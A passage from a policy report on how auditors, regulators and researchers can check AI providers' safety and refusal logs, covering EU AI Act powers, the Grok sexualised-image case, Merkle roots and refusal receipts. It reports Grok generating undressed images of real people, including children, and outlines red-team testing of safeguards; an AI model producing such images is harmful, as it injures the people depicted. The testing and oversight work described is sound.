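- AAL-3 goes further, with fewer assumptions and more direct checks, but isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
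- AAL-4, which isn't feasible yet either, would let the auditor rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect the findings.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI, meaning models within about a year of the most capable, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's work at Anthropic appears to be moving toward AAL-2, because METR can examine the company's practices as well as its models. Transluce's work at OpenAI is closer to AAL-1, because OpenAI approves the models and documents in advance. At either level, a determined provider could still deceive an auditor, for example by leaving a whole system out of the log.

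The levels describe whole audits, so they don't specify which log records an auditor must see, but they could be adapted to do so fairly easily. At AAL-1, the auditor might check samples that the provider supplies, while AAL-2 would require the auditor to draw the samples and inspect the logging code. AAL-4 would require evidence from outside the provider's control, such as old Merkle roots and network records from another company.

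Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the conditions behind them change, which suits safety logs well. If an auditor confirms in May that a provider logs every agent, and the provider launches a new agent service in June, the finding no longer covers the whole company. Automated checks could flag the change within hours. The full report would go to the provider's board and sometimes to regulators, and the public would get a redacted version.

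METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* focuses on what an auditor should investigate: whether training may hide evidence of worse misbehaviour, whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up a company's own research. METR also asks that researchers have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. It wants timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access.

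More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter calling for similar minimum conditions, Reuters reported. The letter adds protection from retaliation. OpenAI's principles overlap with these proposals, but OpenAI wants the company and the assessor to agree on scope and access before testing starts. Agreeing in advance makes it easier to plan the work and protect sensitive systems, but it can also prevent an assessor from following a lead. For example, the date limits on the Hugging Face investigation excluded the later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors change the scope when new problems emerge.

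Time is often what evaluators lack most. Several have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then got only four days. A log audit could take place after release, so a launch date needn't limit it in the same way, but old records may be lost while the parties negotiate.

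Even generous access doesn't guarantee a sound result, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Six METR researchers at Anthropic have to read internal reviews, incident records and training documents while designing their own tests. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, commented in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Companies like his may have an interest in more security work, but the arithmetic supports him. If all six read for 40 hours a week at 250 words a minute, they would cover 3.6 million words a week, and some pairs of the longest agent transcripts probably contain more than that. METR has nevertheless published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. An auditor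 with a small team should report which records people read, which ones they searched with software and which nobody examined.

### Who appoints the auditor, who pays and what else they sell

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison holds for daily access but not for the source of the examiners' authority. Financial audits of listed companies are a closer match, because there too the company hires and pays a private firm to examine it.

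| | Financial auditor of a US listed company | Resident bank examiner | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | Independent directors of the company | The regulator | The AI provider |
| Who pays them | The company | The regulator, often from fees on banks | METR takes no payment; the other terms are not reported |
| Other business with the company | The law bars many services | Conflict rules restrict it | No common rule |
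| Can the company end the arrangement? | Yes, but it must disclose a change of auditor | No | The provider's consent is necessary |

A provider that chooses its own evaluator can influence the findings without interfering with the report, because it can avoid evaluators known for harsh findings. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US listed companies. The nonprofit could revoke an AI auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the nonprofit's standards.

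METR avoids one conflict of interest by refusing payment from AI companies for its assessments. It has other funding, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But according to NPR, METR has acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with AI company employees and that some of its people have close personal relationships with them. Even with independent funding, an evaluator that specialises in unreleased models would lose much of its work without the companies' consent.

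Accenture has a commercial conflict of interest because its Faculty business evaluates Anthropic's models while another part of the firm helps Anthropic promote its AI tools to large companies. If Faculty found that Anthropic's safety logs were unreliable, the finding could hurt sales that benefit Accenture. NPR found that the companies' press releases didn't address the potential conflict. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical". Readers of Faculty's report should know about the conflict, though it doesn't prove that Faculty will be lenient.

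Zvi Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence. However, Goodfire's main task at OpenAI is to help the company's researchers find and fix problems, which Mowshowitz thinks resembles contract work. That work may make the models safer, but it doesn't give the public an independent opinion on OpenAI's logs.

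Stricter rules on conflicts of interest would help. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Brundage and colleagues would add a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. But only a few dozen organisations do this work, and people who understand a provider's logging systems have often worked at one. Several evaluators' employees also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the proposed standards come partly from people whose organisations would have to meet them. Public disclosure of each evaluator's past employers, investments and other contracts would be easier to introduce than a long cooling-off period, and would let readers judge the conflicts for themselves.

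### What the White House Accord and the audit laws add

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary and, as Reuters noted, doesn't specify how the reviews should work. OpenAI counts its four assessments towards this commitment. But a company could claim to meet the commitment by hiring a single evaluator it chose to review documents it had selected.

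Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies have all the bargaining power in these negotiations. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to set how extensive they must be. The EU's AI Act recommends, but doesn't require, that large developers use outside evaluators. Illinois's SB 315 mandates outside audits. In California, AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, while SB 813 would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems.

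An enrolment law would make the auditors' identities public but wouldn't give them access to any logs. A law requiring providers to hire an auditor would also leave the most important terms to a private contract unless it specified them. To give the auditor access to raw logs, the law would have to grant the right to inspect the logging code and the history of retention settings, run queries, and draw random samples from every system the company operates. It would also have to set out what happens when the provider refuses, since an auditor without legal powers can only report the refusal or resign.

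## What regulators can demand

Unlike an auditor, a regulator can order a provider to keep its records, fine it for false answers and send inspectors to its offices. But each power comes from a particular law and applies only to the systems and records that law covers. The European Union's AI Act contains detailed rules on logs, but they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest and don't cover ordinary chatbots. EU officials have had separate powers to demand a chatbot's records since August 2026.

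### What compulsion adds

A preservation order forbids a company to delete evidence. In early January 2026 the European Commission ordered the social media platform X to keep all its internal documents and data about the chatbot Grok until the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The data stayed with X, so the Commission could protect the evidence without reading anyone's conversations. Such an order can't recover what a company has already deleted or, on its own, reveal changes to the remaining records. A regulator could detect later changes by demanding a Merkle root of the preserved records on the day of the order.

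Large enough penalties give a company a reason to answer a regulator's requests. The UK's Online Safety Act requires companies to answer requests from Ofcom, the communications regulator, accurately, completely and on time. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring two requests, for its assessment of the risk of illegal content and for its worldwide revenue. BetaNews' *UK regulators hit 4chan with paltry fine for failure to comply* (2025) shows that Ofcom had made the first request six months earlier. Ofcom added £100 a day for up to 60 days, so 4chan faced at most £26,000. The law allows fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A large AI provider might find it cheaper to pay £26,000 than to search its logs.

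A penalty for false answers works only if somebody notices that an answer is false. A regulator that asks how many requests a system refused in March needs an earlier root hash of the log, or a second source, to check the provider's number. An inspection can supply the second source, because inspectors can copy bills as well as logs, compare the two and ask the staff about any difference. Voluntary auditors could do the same only if the provider let them see the bills.

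Companies may still give incomplete replies, as California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of doing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, is also investigating AI companies. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the inquiry covers Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. Such investigations are normally confidential, so outsiders may not learn which records the FTC has obtained unless it brings a case.

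### The AI Act, article by article

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the high-risk rules and giving new powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI.

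| Article | What it provides | Does it reach a general chatbot? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 19 | Providers keep those logs for at least six months | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | Organisations that use the systems keep the logs they control for at least six months | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
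| 21 | Authorities can obtain the logs on a reasoned request | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 74 | Authorities can see documentation, training data and, as a last resort, source code | No | August 2026, though the main high-risk duties come later |
| 75a | The AI Office can demand information, order retention and inspect | Yes, if one company makes both the chatbot and its model | August 2026 |
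| 78 | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Yes | August 2025 |
| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and information about a model | Yes, through its model | August 2026 |
| 92 | The AI Office can evaluate a model | Yes, through its model | August 2026 |
| 101 | The Commission can fine model providers | Yes, through its model | August 2026 |

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. The EU postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

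### Logs of high-risk systems

Article 12 lets providers decide much of what to log. The text of *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu says a system must record events that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its use. It gives specific requirements only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The provider of a hiring tool decides which events are relevant, at least until standards specify them.

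A provider might leave out *interaction traces*. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. For example, a log of a hiring system's outputs will look normal even if a recruiter approves every rejection without reading it.

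The retention period is also short compared with the time an investigation can take. Suppose a provider builds a hiring tool on its own model, and the tool wrongly rejects an applicant on 10 January 2028. The provider may be free to delete the record after 10 July. If a national authority refers the case to the AI Office on 1 April, the Office has until 1 August to say whether it will act. The Office has five years after an infringement to impose a fine, but by then the most useful evidence may be gone. As soon as the referral arrives, the Office should therefore order the provider to keep the records.

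Article 21 entitles authorities to the logs that the provider controls. If a hospital runs a system on its own servers, the authorities will have to get the remaining logs from the hospital. *Article 74* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also gives them access to technical documentation and to the data used to train and test the system. They can get source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and only after other tests and audits have failed or proved insufficient. The logging code would probably meet the first condition, since Article 12 requires logging. But an authority might spend months on other tests before it could read the code and find out that the logger skips certain requests.

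### What the AI Office can demand from a chatbot's provider

Under the EU AI Act, a general chatbot is not high-risk merely because someone asks it for hiring advice. If an employer turns it into a hiring tool, the Act treats the employer as the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer must arrange the logging. The company that made the chatbot still has no duty under Article 12 to log its ordinary conversations.

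The AI Office can still demand whatever records the company does keep. It is the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Exceptions include systems for police and border guards. The Office has had this role since 2 August 2026, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms such as X.

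In the European Union, Article 75a lets the Office ask a company for information by simple request or by formal decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but any reply must be correct. It must answer a formal decision, and the Office can fine it for an incomplete or false answer. The Office can also order a company to explain its systems, give access to them and retain any data needed to check compliance. During an inspection, officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms.

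The Office can also test a chatbot without announcing itself. Article 75a gives it the powers of ordinary product inspectors, and the EU's general law on market surveillance allows those inspectors to acquire samples under a cover identity. Officials could therefore open accounts as ordinary users, send test requests and later demand the matching log records. The provider would find these tests harder to recognise.

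All these powers are for enforcing the AI Act, so they extend only as far as its rules. The Office could ask for records that show whether a chatbot tells people they are talking to a machine, or whether it breaks one of the Act's prohibitions. It would have a much weaker case for demanding the log of a chatbot that refuses lawful questions about sexual health, because the Act doesn't require a general chatbot to answer them.

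The possible fines are far larger than the one 4chan received. The Act sets each maximum as a fixed sum or a share of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company:

| Conduct | Maximum fine | For a company with a turnover of €10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking one of the Act's prohibitions | €35 million or 7% | €700 million |
| Defying an order from the AI Office about a chatbot | €15 million or 3% | €300 million |
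| Giving the AI Office false or incomplete information about a chatbot | €7.5 million or 1% | €100 million |
| Refusing information about a model, or giving false information | €15 million or 3% | €300 million |

The Office can also charge a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it disobeys certain orders, or about €1.4 million a day in this example. Under these maximums, a company with something to hide about its chatbot risks less by giving a misleading answer than by refusing to answer. A misleading answer is also harder to detect, so the lower maximum seems a mistake.

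### Powers over the model itself

Articles 91, 92 and 101 concern the model a chatbot runs on. The Act requires model providers to write technical documentation, and those with the most capable models must also track and report serious incidents. Under Article 91, the Commission may request this documentation or any further information it needs to assess compliance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* shows. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before the Commission sends a request. That could help officials ask for the right records, but it also warns the company which records they want.

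If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the Office can also evaluate a model to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or to its source code, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*. This access would let officials see how the model behaves now, but to find out what it did in the past they would still need the logs, which they would have to obtain under Article 91 or 75a.

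None of these articles requires a provider to sign its logs, publish Merkle roots or involve outside witnesses. A provider could meet Article 12 with an ordinary database that its own staff can edit. The Office's power to demand information might cover a Merkle root for records under a retention order, but the Act doesn't mention roots. A technical standard could require them more clearly, and standard-writers still have time to add this before December 2027.

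### The Grok images

The inquiries into Grok began before the AI Office had most of these powers. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and it undressed children as well as adults. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a Center for Countering Digital Hate figure of 23,000 or more child sexual abuse images. Another research group, AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the week after Christmas and found people in "minimal attire" in over half of the material, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. A Google model classified the people in 2 per cent of those images as 18 or younger, but automated age estimates give only a rough idea of how many showed children.

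X maintained that it removed illegal content, suspended the accounts responsible and cooperated with the authorities, according to Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three earlier reports to the EU mentioned Grok as a risk, even though it was part of the platform. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and described the controls as managed.

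X curated by omission when it left out Grok, an entire service, and hashes wouldn't have exposed this. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X or a related system. X may read the law differently, and the Commission's investigation could settle the question for other platforms too.

Ofcom acted quickly at first. It contacted X on 5 January, demanded an explanation by the 9th and received one on time. On the 12th it opened a formal investigation (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Ofcom was examining whether X had assessed the risk of illegal images before changing its service, tried to prevent them and removed them quickly.

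By October, Ofcom had used its formal powers to collect what it called "an extensive amount of information". It had examined how X assessed risks, how easily users could report illegal content and how X decided what to do with their reports. It had not yet reached a provisional decision. Ofcom must let X respond to a provisional decision before making a final one, so the case will probably run well into 2027 unless Ofcom drops it.

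The Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle's article appeared. X's only fine under the DSA, €120 million, predates the Grok incident. The preservation order described in January was due to expire at the end of December, so the Commission needed to extend it unless it already had copies of the evidence.

### How much the regulators had to take on trust

Outsiders could partly test the company's account of Grok's moderation without logs, although Kamimura's case for checkable refusal logs rests on the claim that they could not. Many of the images were public, so researchers could count them. Reuters found that Grok continued to produce sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

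Ofcom also does not rely solely on X's word. While gathering evidence, it found that some accounts could view pornography on X without passing an age check, and X then changed its service. Separately, Ofcom is checking X's figures on reports of terrorist and hateful posts against its own tests. X had promised to review these reports within 24 hours on average, and at least 85 per cent of them within 48 hours. Its first quarterly figures met both targets, but Ofcom remains concerned about how well X removes illegal posts. Reviewing a terrorist video within an hour would improve X's average even if X wrongly left the video up.

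Kamimura's claim is stronger for requests that left no public trace. Public posts can't show how many requests Grok refused, how many images people made in private, or what the safeguards did before and after the company changed them. Ofcom's October update doesn't mention a record of refusals. The regulator couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app, because the Online Safety Act doesn't fully cover chatbots. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, restricted the app after talks with Ofcom, but Ofcom had no power to demand the app's logs for an investigation of those images.

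If the same thing happened today, the AI Office could demand records from both versions of Grok. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for that purpose, and general systems where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Under the amending regulation, safeguards are adequate if they are up to date and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images.

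A provider would need evidence to show this, and its refusal log would be an obvious source. But the provider could pad the log with easy refusals to make it look better, so officials should also run their own tests. The regulation leaves room for authorities and testers to generate illegal images to check a system, where national law permits it.

### Can regulators understand what they receive?

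A regulator that gains access to 1,300 agent transcripts will have the same trouble reading them as the investigators at OpenAI, who had to leave most of the work to an AI model. Critics of state oversight doubt that governments can hire enough people with the right skills. The EU seems to share this concern, since the amending regulation calls for "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" with technical expertise at the AI Office. But the regulation makes the hiring subject to the ordinary budget process, so it doesn't guarantee any posts.

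The Office can hire outside experts and auditors, and it can recover its costs from companies that break the rules. This eases the shortage, though many of the experts will come from the same small group of organisations that depend on AI companies for access. Ofcom's discovery about age checks suggests that regulators can find important faults without matching the expertise of a company's engineers. Many useful checks on a log, such as comparing it with bills or looking up planted requests, require persistence more than knowledge of how models work.

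### Can a company win over its regulator?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. Officials who hold structured dialogues with a provider every month may start to see problems from the provider's side, and may hope to work there later. The AI Act also lets the Office end a case if the company makes binding promises. Under the DSA, the Commission has provisionally found violations in 20 cases but fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It recently closed one case against Facebook and Instagram after their owner, Meta, offered concessions.

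The small number of fines doesn't prove that the industry has captured the European Commission. The Commission says that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants better services, not penalties for their own sake. Vergnolle reports that the US government is also pushing Europe to enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA) less strictly. A company's promise can be more useful than a fine if someone checks that the company keeps it.

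The AI Act provides some protection against a lenient regulator. The Office must publish the main content of its decisions on fines and providers' commitments, and it can reopen a case if the provider gave it false information. But readers won't see the logs behind a decision. If the provider had published its roots, a court or a later investigator could at least confirm that the Office had examined the original records.

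### Should the state be able to read private conversations?

People tell chatbots about their health, politics and legal troubles. A regulator that can copy a popular chatbot's logs could learn who asked about an abortion or planned a protest, and a future government might use those records for other purposes. User privacy is a better reason for caution than trade secrets, because a company can defend itself in court, while users may never find out that anyone read their messages.

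Under Article 75a of the AI Act, officials may use what they collect only to enforce the Act. Article 78 requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect it and delete it once it is no longer needed. A judge must approve an on-site inspection where national law requires it, but may not decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Office's case file. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review the legality of the decision to inspect, and it may do so after an inspector has already copied someone's conversation.

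Regulators can do much of their work without reading users' conversations. Officials should be able to routinely demand roots, totals, retention settings, safeguard policies and alerts about a company's own agents, because these reveal little or nothing about individual users. When they do need the text of requests, they can start with a random sample without names, or have an approved program search the records on attested hardware. Reading a named person's conversations should require a judge's approval in each case. The law doesn't currently distinguish between these kinds of access, so users depend on officials to use their powers sparingly.

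### Which country's rules apply?

Most large AI providers are American, but the AI Office can enter premises only in the EU. An inspector who visits a sales office in Dublin may find that the engineers and servers are in California. The Office can inspect remotely and base fines on worldwide turnover, so a company with many European customers has good reason to cooperate. A company with few customers or assets in Europe has less reason, as Ofcom's experience with 4chan suggests.

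Laws can also conflict. A European user may have the right to have a conversation deleted when an American court has ordered the company to keep it, as happened with ChatGPT's logs in the copyright case. Regulators could reduce these conflicts by limiting preservation orders to particular dates and types of record, and having the preserved copies stored apart from the company's working systems.

Even within the EU, one set of officials can't freely use what another has obtained. The amending regulation allows the Commission to use information from a DSA case to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees, and the same applies in reverse. If X refused, the AI Office would have to demand the Grok records again under its own powers. The rule protects companies and users from open-ended searches, but also lets a provider send each regulator a different selection of records. Published roots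 would let both regulators check that their records came from the same log without sharing any conversations.

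## What researchers, users and the public can check

Researchers and users can't force a provider to open its log, but they could check a lot themselves if providers published the parts that don't reveal anyone's conversations. The rest should go only to vetted researchers.

### What to publish and what to restrict

| Material | Who should see it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle roots, with dates and numbers of records | Everyone | They reveal nothing that users wrote |
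| Consistency proofs between published roots | Everyone | They consist only of hashes |
| Verification keys, with their dates of use | Everyone | Without them, outsiders can't check a signature |
| Weekly totals of attempts, outputs, refusals and errors for each service | Everyone | Large totals identify nobody |
| Definitions of the labels, and the history of changes to the log format | Everyone | Readers can't interpret the totals without them |
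| Random samples of records with their text | Vetted researchers | They contain private conversations |
| Incident transcripts | Vetted researchers, with a summary for everyone | They may describe attacks that still work |
| Risk scores of individual requests | Vetted researchers | Attackers could use them to find wordings that pass |

In revision 01 of the refusal draft, Kamimura similarly asks providers to publish their verification keys but to let only authorised auditors query the transparency service's log.

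The definitions matter because, under Revision 01, a count of refusals might include people who got only a warning. That revision allows a DENY record to list "WARN" as the action taken. Later revisions drop that field, along with the one for the version of the content policy. If a provider rewrites its policy but keeps the old name, the records won't show the change, so readers need a public history of the policy.

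### What anyone could do with the open part

A student who copies a root from the provider's website in January can use a consistency proof in June to check that the provider has only added records since. The provider can't tell who has saved which root, so it can't rewrite old records without risking detection. Two people who hold different signed roots for the same number of records have found a split view.

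Totals can expose faults too. Revision 01 includes a sample manifest for an imaginary provider that logged 145,000 attempts in January and the same number of outcomes: 140,000 outputs, 4,500 refusals and 500 errors. The manifest gives the total number of records as 150,000, when attempts and outcomes add up to 290,000. This is only a slip in an example, but if a real provider published such figures, anyone could question them without reading the records.

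Outsiders have to combine the totals with their own tests to learn how well the safeguards work. The system in the sample refused 3.1 per cent of all requests, but that figure is a poor measure of safety because most requests to an image generator are harmless. Suppose researchers send it 200 requests that the policy forbids, and it refuses 150, or 75 per cent. If it refuses forbidden requests from ordinary users at the same rate and never refuses a harmless one, its 4,500 refusals imply about 6,000 forbidden requests, of which about 1,500 got through. With only 200 tests, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from 69 to 81 per cent, so between about 1,100 and 2,000 forbidden requests could have got through.

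Both assumptions are weak. Researchers probably write subtler requests than most users do, and every system refuses some harmless requests. Either problem makes the estimate too high, so the researchers couldn't present it as a finding. But if the provider claimed to stop 99 per cent of forbidden requests, the researchers could reasonably ask why a quarter of their own succeeded.

Outsiders can sometimes show that a published total is wrong without making any assumptions. If testers together collect 500 refusals from a service in one day and the provider publishes a total of 300 for that day, the total is wrong. Public outputs also set a minimum for the total. According to Kamimura, Grok produced about 4.4 million images in nine days during the January 2026 incident, so xAI would have had to explain a published total far below that.

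The open part can't show whether the log includes one particular request. For that, the person who made the request needs a receipt.

### The refusal receipt

Revision 01, dated 29 January 2026, defines a refusal receipt as a cryptographic token that proves to a user that the system processed and refused their request. The system creates the receipt after the transparency service confirms that the DENY record has been entered, and sends it to the user with the refusal. Kamimura writes that a user could use the receipt to check that the log includes the request, to appeal with evidence, or to show other people that the system refused the request.

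The person who wanted a diagram for a breast cancer leaflet, for instance, could show a regulator both the prompt and the label "non-consensual intimate imagery", and the provider couldn't plausibly deny either. This would work only if the token contained the DENY record with its category, the linked ATTEMPT record with the prompt's hash, the transparency service's receipts for both, and any salt used in the hash. Revision 01 doesn't specify the token's contents. If the token had only the provider's signature, it would show that the provider had acknowledged a refusal but not that the refusal was in the log. Appeals are also unfinished, as the notes on changes list two new record types for them that the text never defines.

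Users would get the token only after a refusal, so neither someone who obtained a forbidden picture nor the person shown in it would get one. Revision 01 already has most of what is needed to fix this, because the system obtains a receipt for the ATTEMPT before it checks the request. If it gave the user that receipt immediately, every user would have evidence, whatever the outcome.

A receipt is weak evidence of innocence, because someone could get a refusal from one image generator, make the picture with another, and present the receipt as an alibi. Receipts can also endanger the people who hold them. In a country that bans abortion, a saved prompt about abortion and its receipt would prove what the user had asked, so users should be able to decline receipts.

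Kamimura dropped the refusal receipt from the definitions in revision 02, dated one day later, and the list of changes doesn't mention the removal. The reason may be that this revision narrowed the draft to what each record means. Revision 03 also omits the receipt, though Kamimura still complains there that when a system refuses a request "there is no receipt". Revision 04, which replaced it on 24 October 2026, repeats the complaint and still omits the receipt. Kamimura adds there that no regulator, court or auditor has accepted an evidence pack containing these records.

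### How Europe vets researchers

For material that shouldn't be public, the EU already has a working system. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. It gives researchers two routes to data:

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers can get | Data that anyone can see on the service | Data inside the company, such as records of moderation decisions |
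| Who qualifies | Researchers, including those at nonprofits | Researchers at a university or other research organisation |
| Who decides | The company, under the Commission's supervision | The regulator in the EU country where the company is based |
| Permitted purpose | Research on systemic risks in the EU | The same, and research on whether the company's countermeasures work |

Researchers on either route must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask for no more than they need. Those who want internal data must also promise to publish their results free of charge. The company then has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend the request. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides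 whether to amend the request.

Article 40(4) became usable on 29 October 2025, when a delegated act (detailed rules the Commission adopts under an existing law) took effect. Companies must now publish an overview of the data they hold, so researchers know what to ask for. The regulator has 80 working days to decide on an application.

Access to public data has been available for longer, but some companies have resisted it. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms forbade eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves and its application process created needless barriers. The fine also covered X's blue checkmarks and its register of advertisements. The case took two years, so the fine came too late for anyone who wanted X's data on the June 2024 European elections. In October 2025 the Commission had also provisionally found that Facebook,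 Instagram and TikTok had burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data.

There is less experience with internal data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using Article 40(4) to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, reduce visits to news sites enough to threaten media pluralism. Outsiders can see the summaries, but Google has the fullest record of what people click on afterwards.

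### ChatGPT under Article 40

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* notes that it is the first AI chatbot to receive this status, and that OpenAI reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of its search function. The extra duties apply from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so researchers can't use Article 40 on ChatGPT yet. Article 40 already covers X, including Grok's public replies, which are posts on the platform.

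It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, the Commission called it a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and can also search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that many people use it without searching, and think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. They have argued since 2023 that the DSA could apply to ChatGPT, so they have a position to defend, but they accept that the Commission hasn't settled the question. If the designation doesn't cover the chat function, researchers may be able to study refused searches but not refused requests for pictures.

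Article 40(12) will probably be of little use for a chatbot because, unlike most posts on a social network, ChatGPT's answers are visible only to the person who asked. Researchers could argue that an answer counts as public if anyone could get it by asking the same question, but no one will be able to test that argument on ChatGPT before January.

To study refusals, researchers would need to apply for data under Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act, and their question would have to concern a systemic risk, such as harm to minors or to elections. A study of whether ChatGPT refuses questions about voting more often in Polish than in German would probably qualify. Business Standard reports that the Commission will supervise ChatGPT together with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which would also decide on the applications.

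Someone who applied in early January could wait until late April for a decision, or until late May if OpenAI asked for changes. If OpenAI kept refusal records for only six months, it would have deleted those from early November by late May. Article 40 doesn't require a company to publish Merkle roots, so vetted researchers would have to trust that their sample came from the full log.

### Protection for independent testers

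Researchers who run their own tests don't need the provider's data, but they may break its terms of use. To test whether an image generator refuses forbidden requests, for example, a researcher has to send it some, and the provider could then close the researcher's account or sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues ask providers to promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. They also ask providers to promise to protect testers' accounts, either by letting independent bodies such as universities approve testers or by giving reasons for each suspension and hearing appeals.

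Approving testers' accounts in advance tells the provider which requests are tests, which is a drawback for anyone checking a log. Restoring suspended accounts on appeal would be better for this purpose.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws after a test, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a way to pass each report on to every company affected, because a prompt that defeats one system often defeats others. If the tester attached a receipt for the ATTEMPT to the report, the provider could find the record at once and couldn't deny that the test had taken place.

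Providers have adopted parts of these proposals. After seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its promise not to sue to some academic research on model safety, though the limits remained vague. In 2025 it offered $25,000 for a reliable way around its biological safeguards, but it chose the participants and required them to keep the work confidential. A company's promise does not protect a tester from criminal prosecution or from a lawsuit by a person shown in a test photograph.

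### The case against openness

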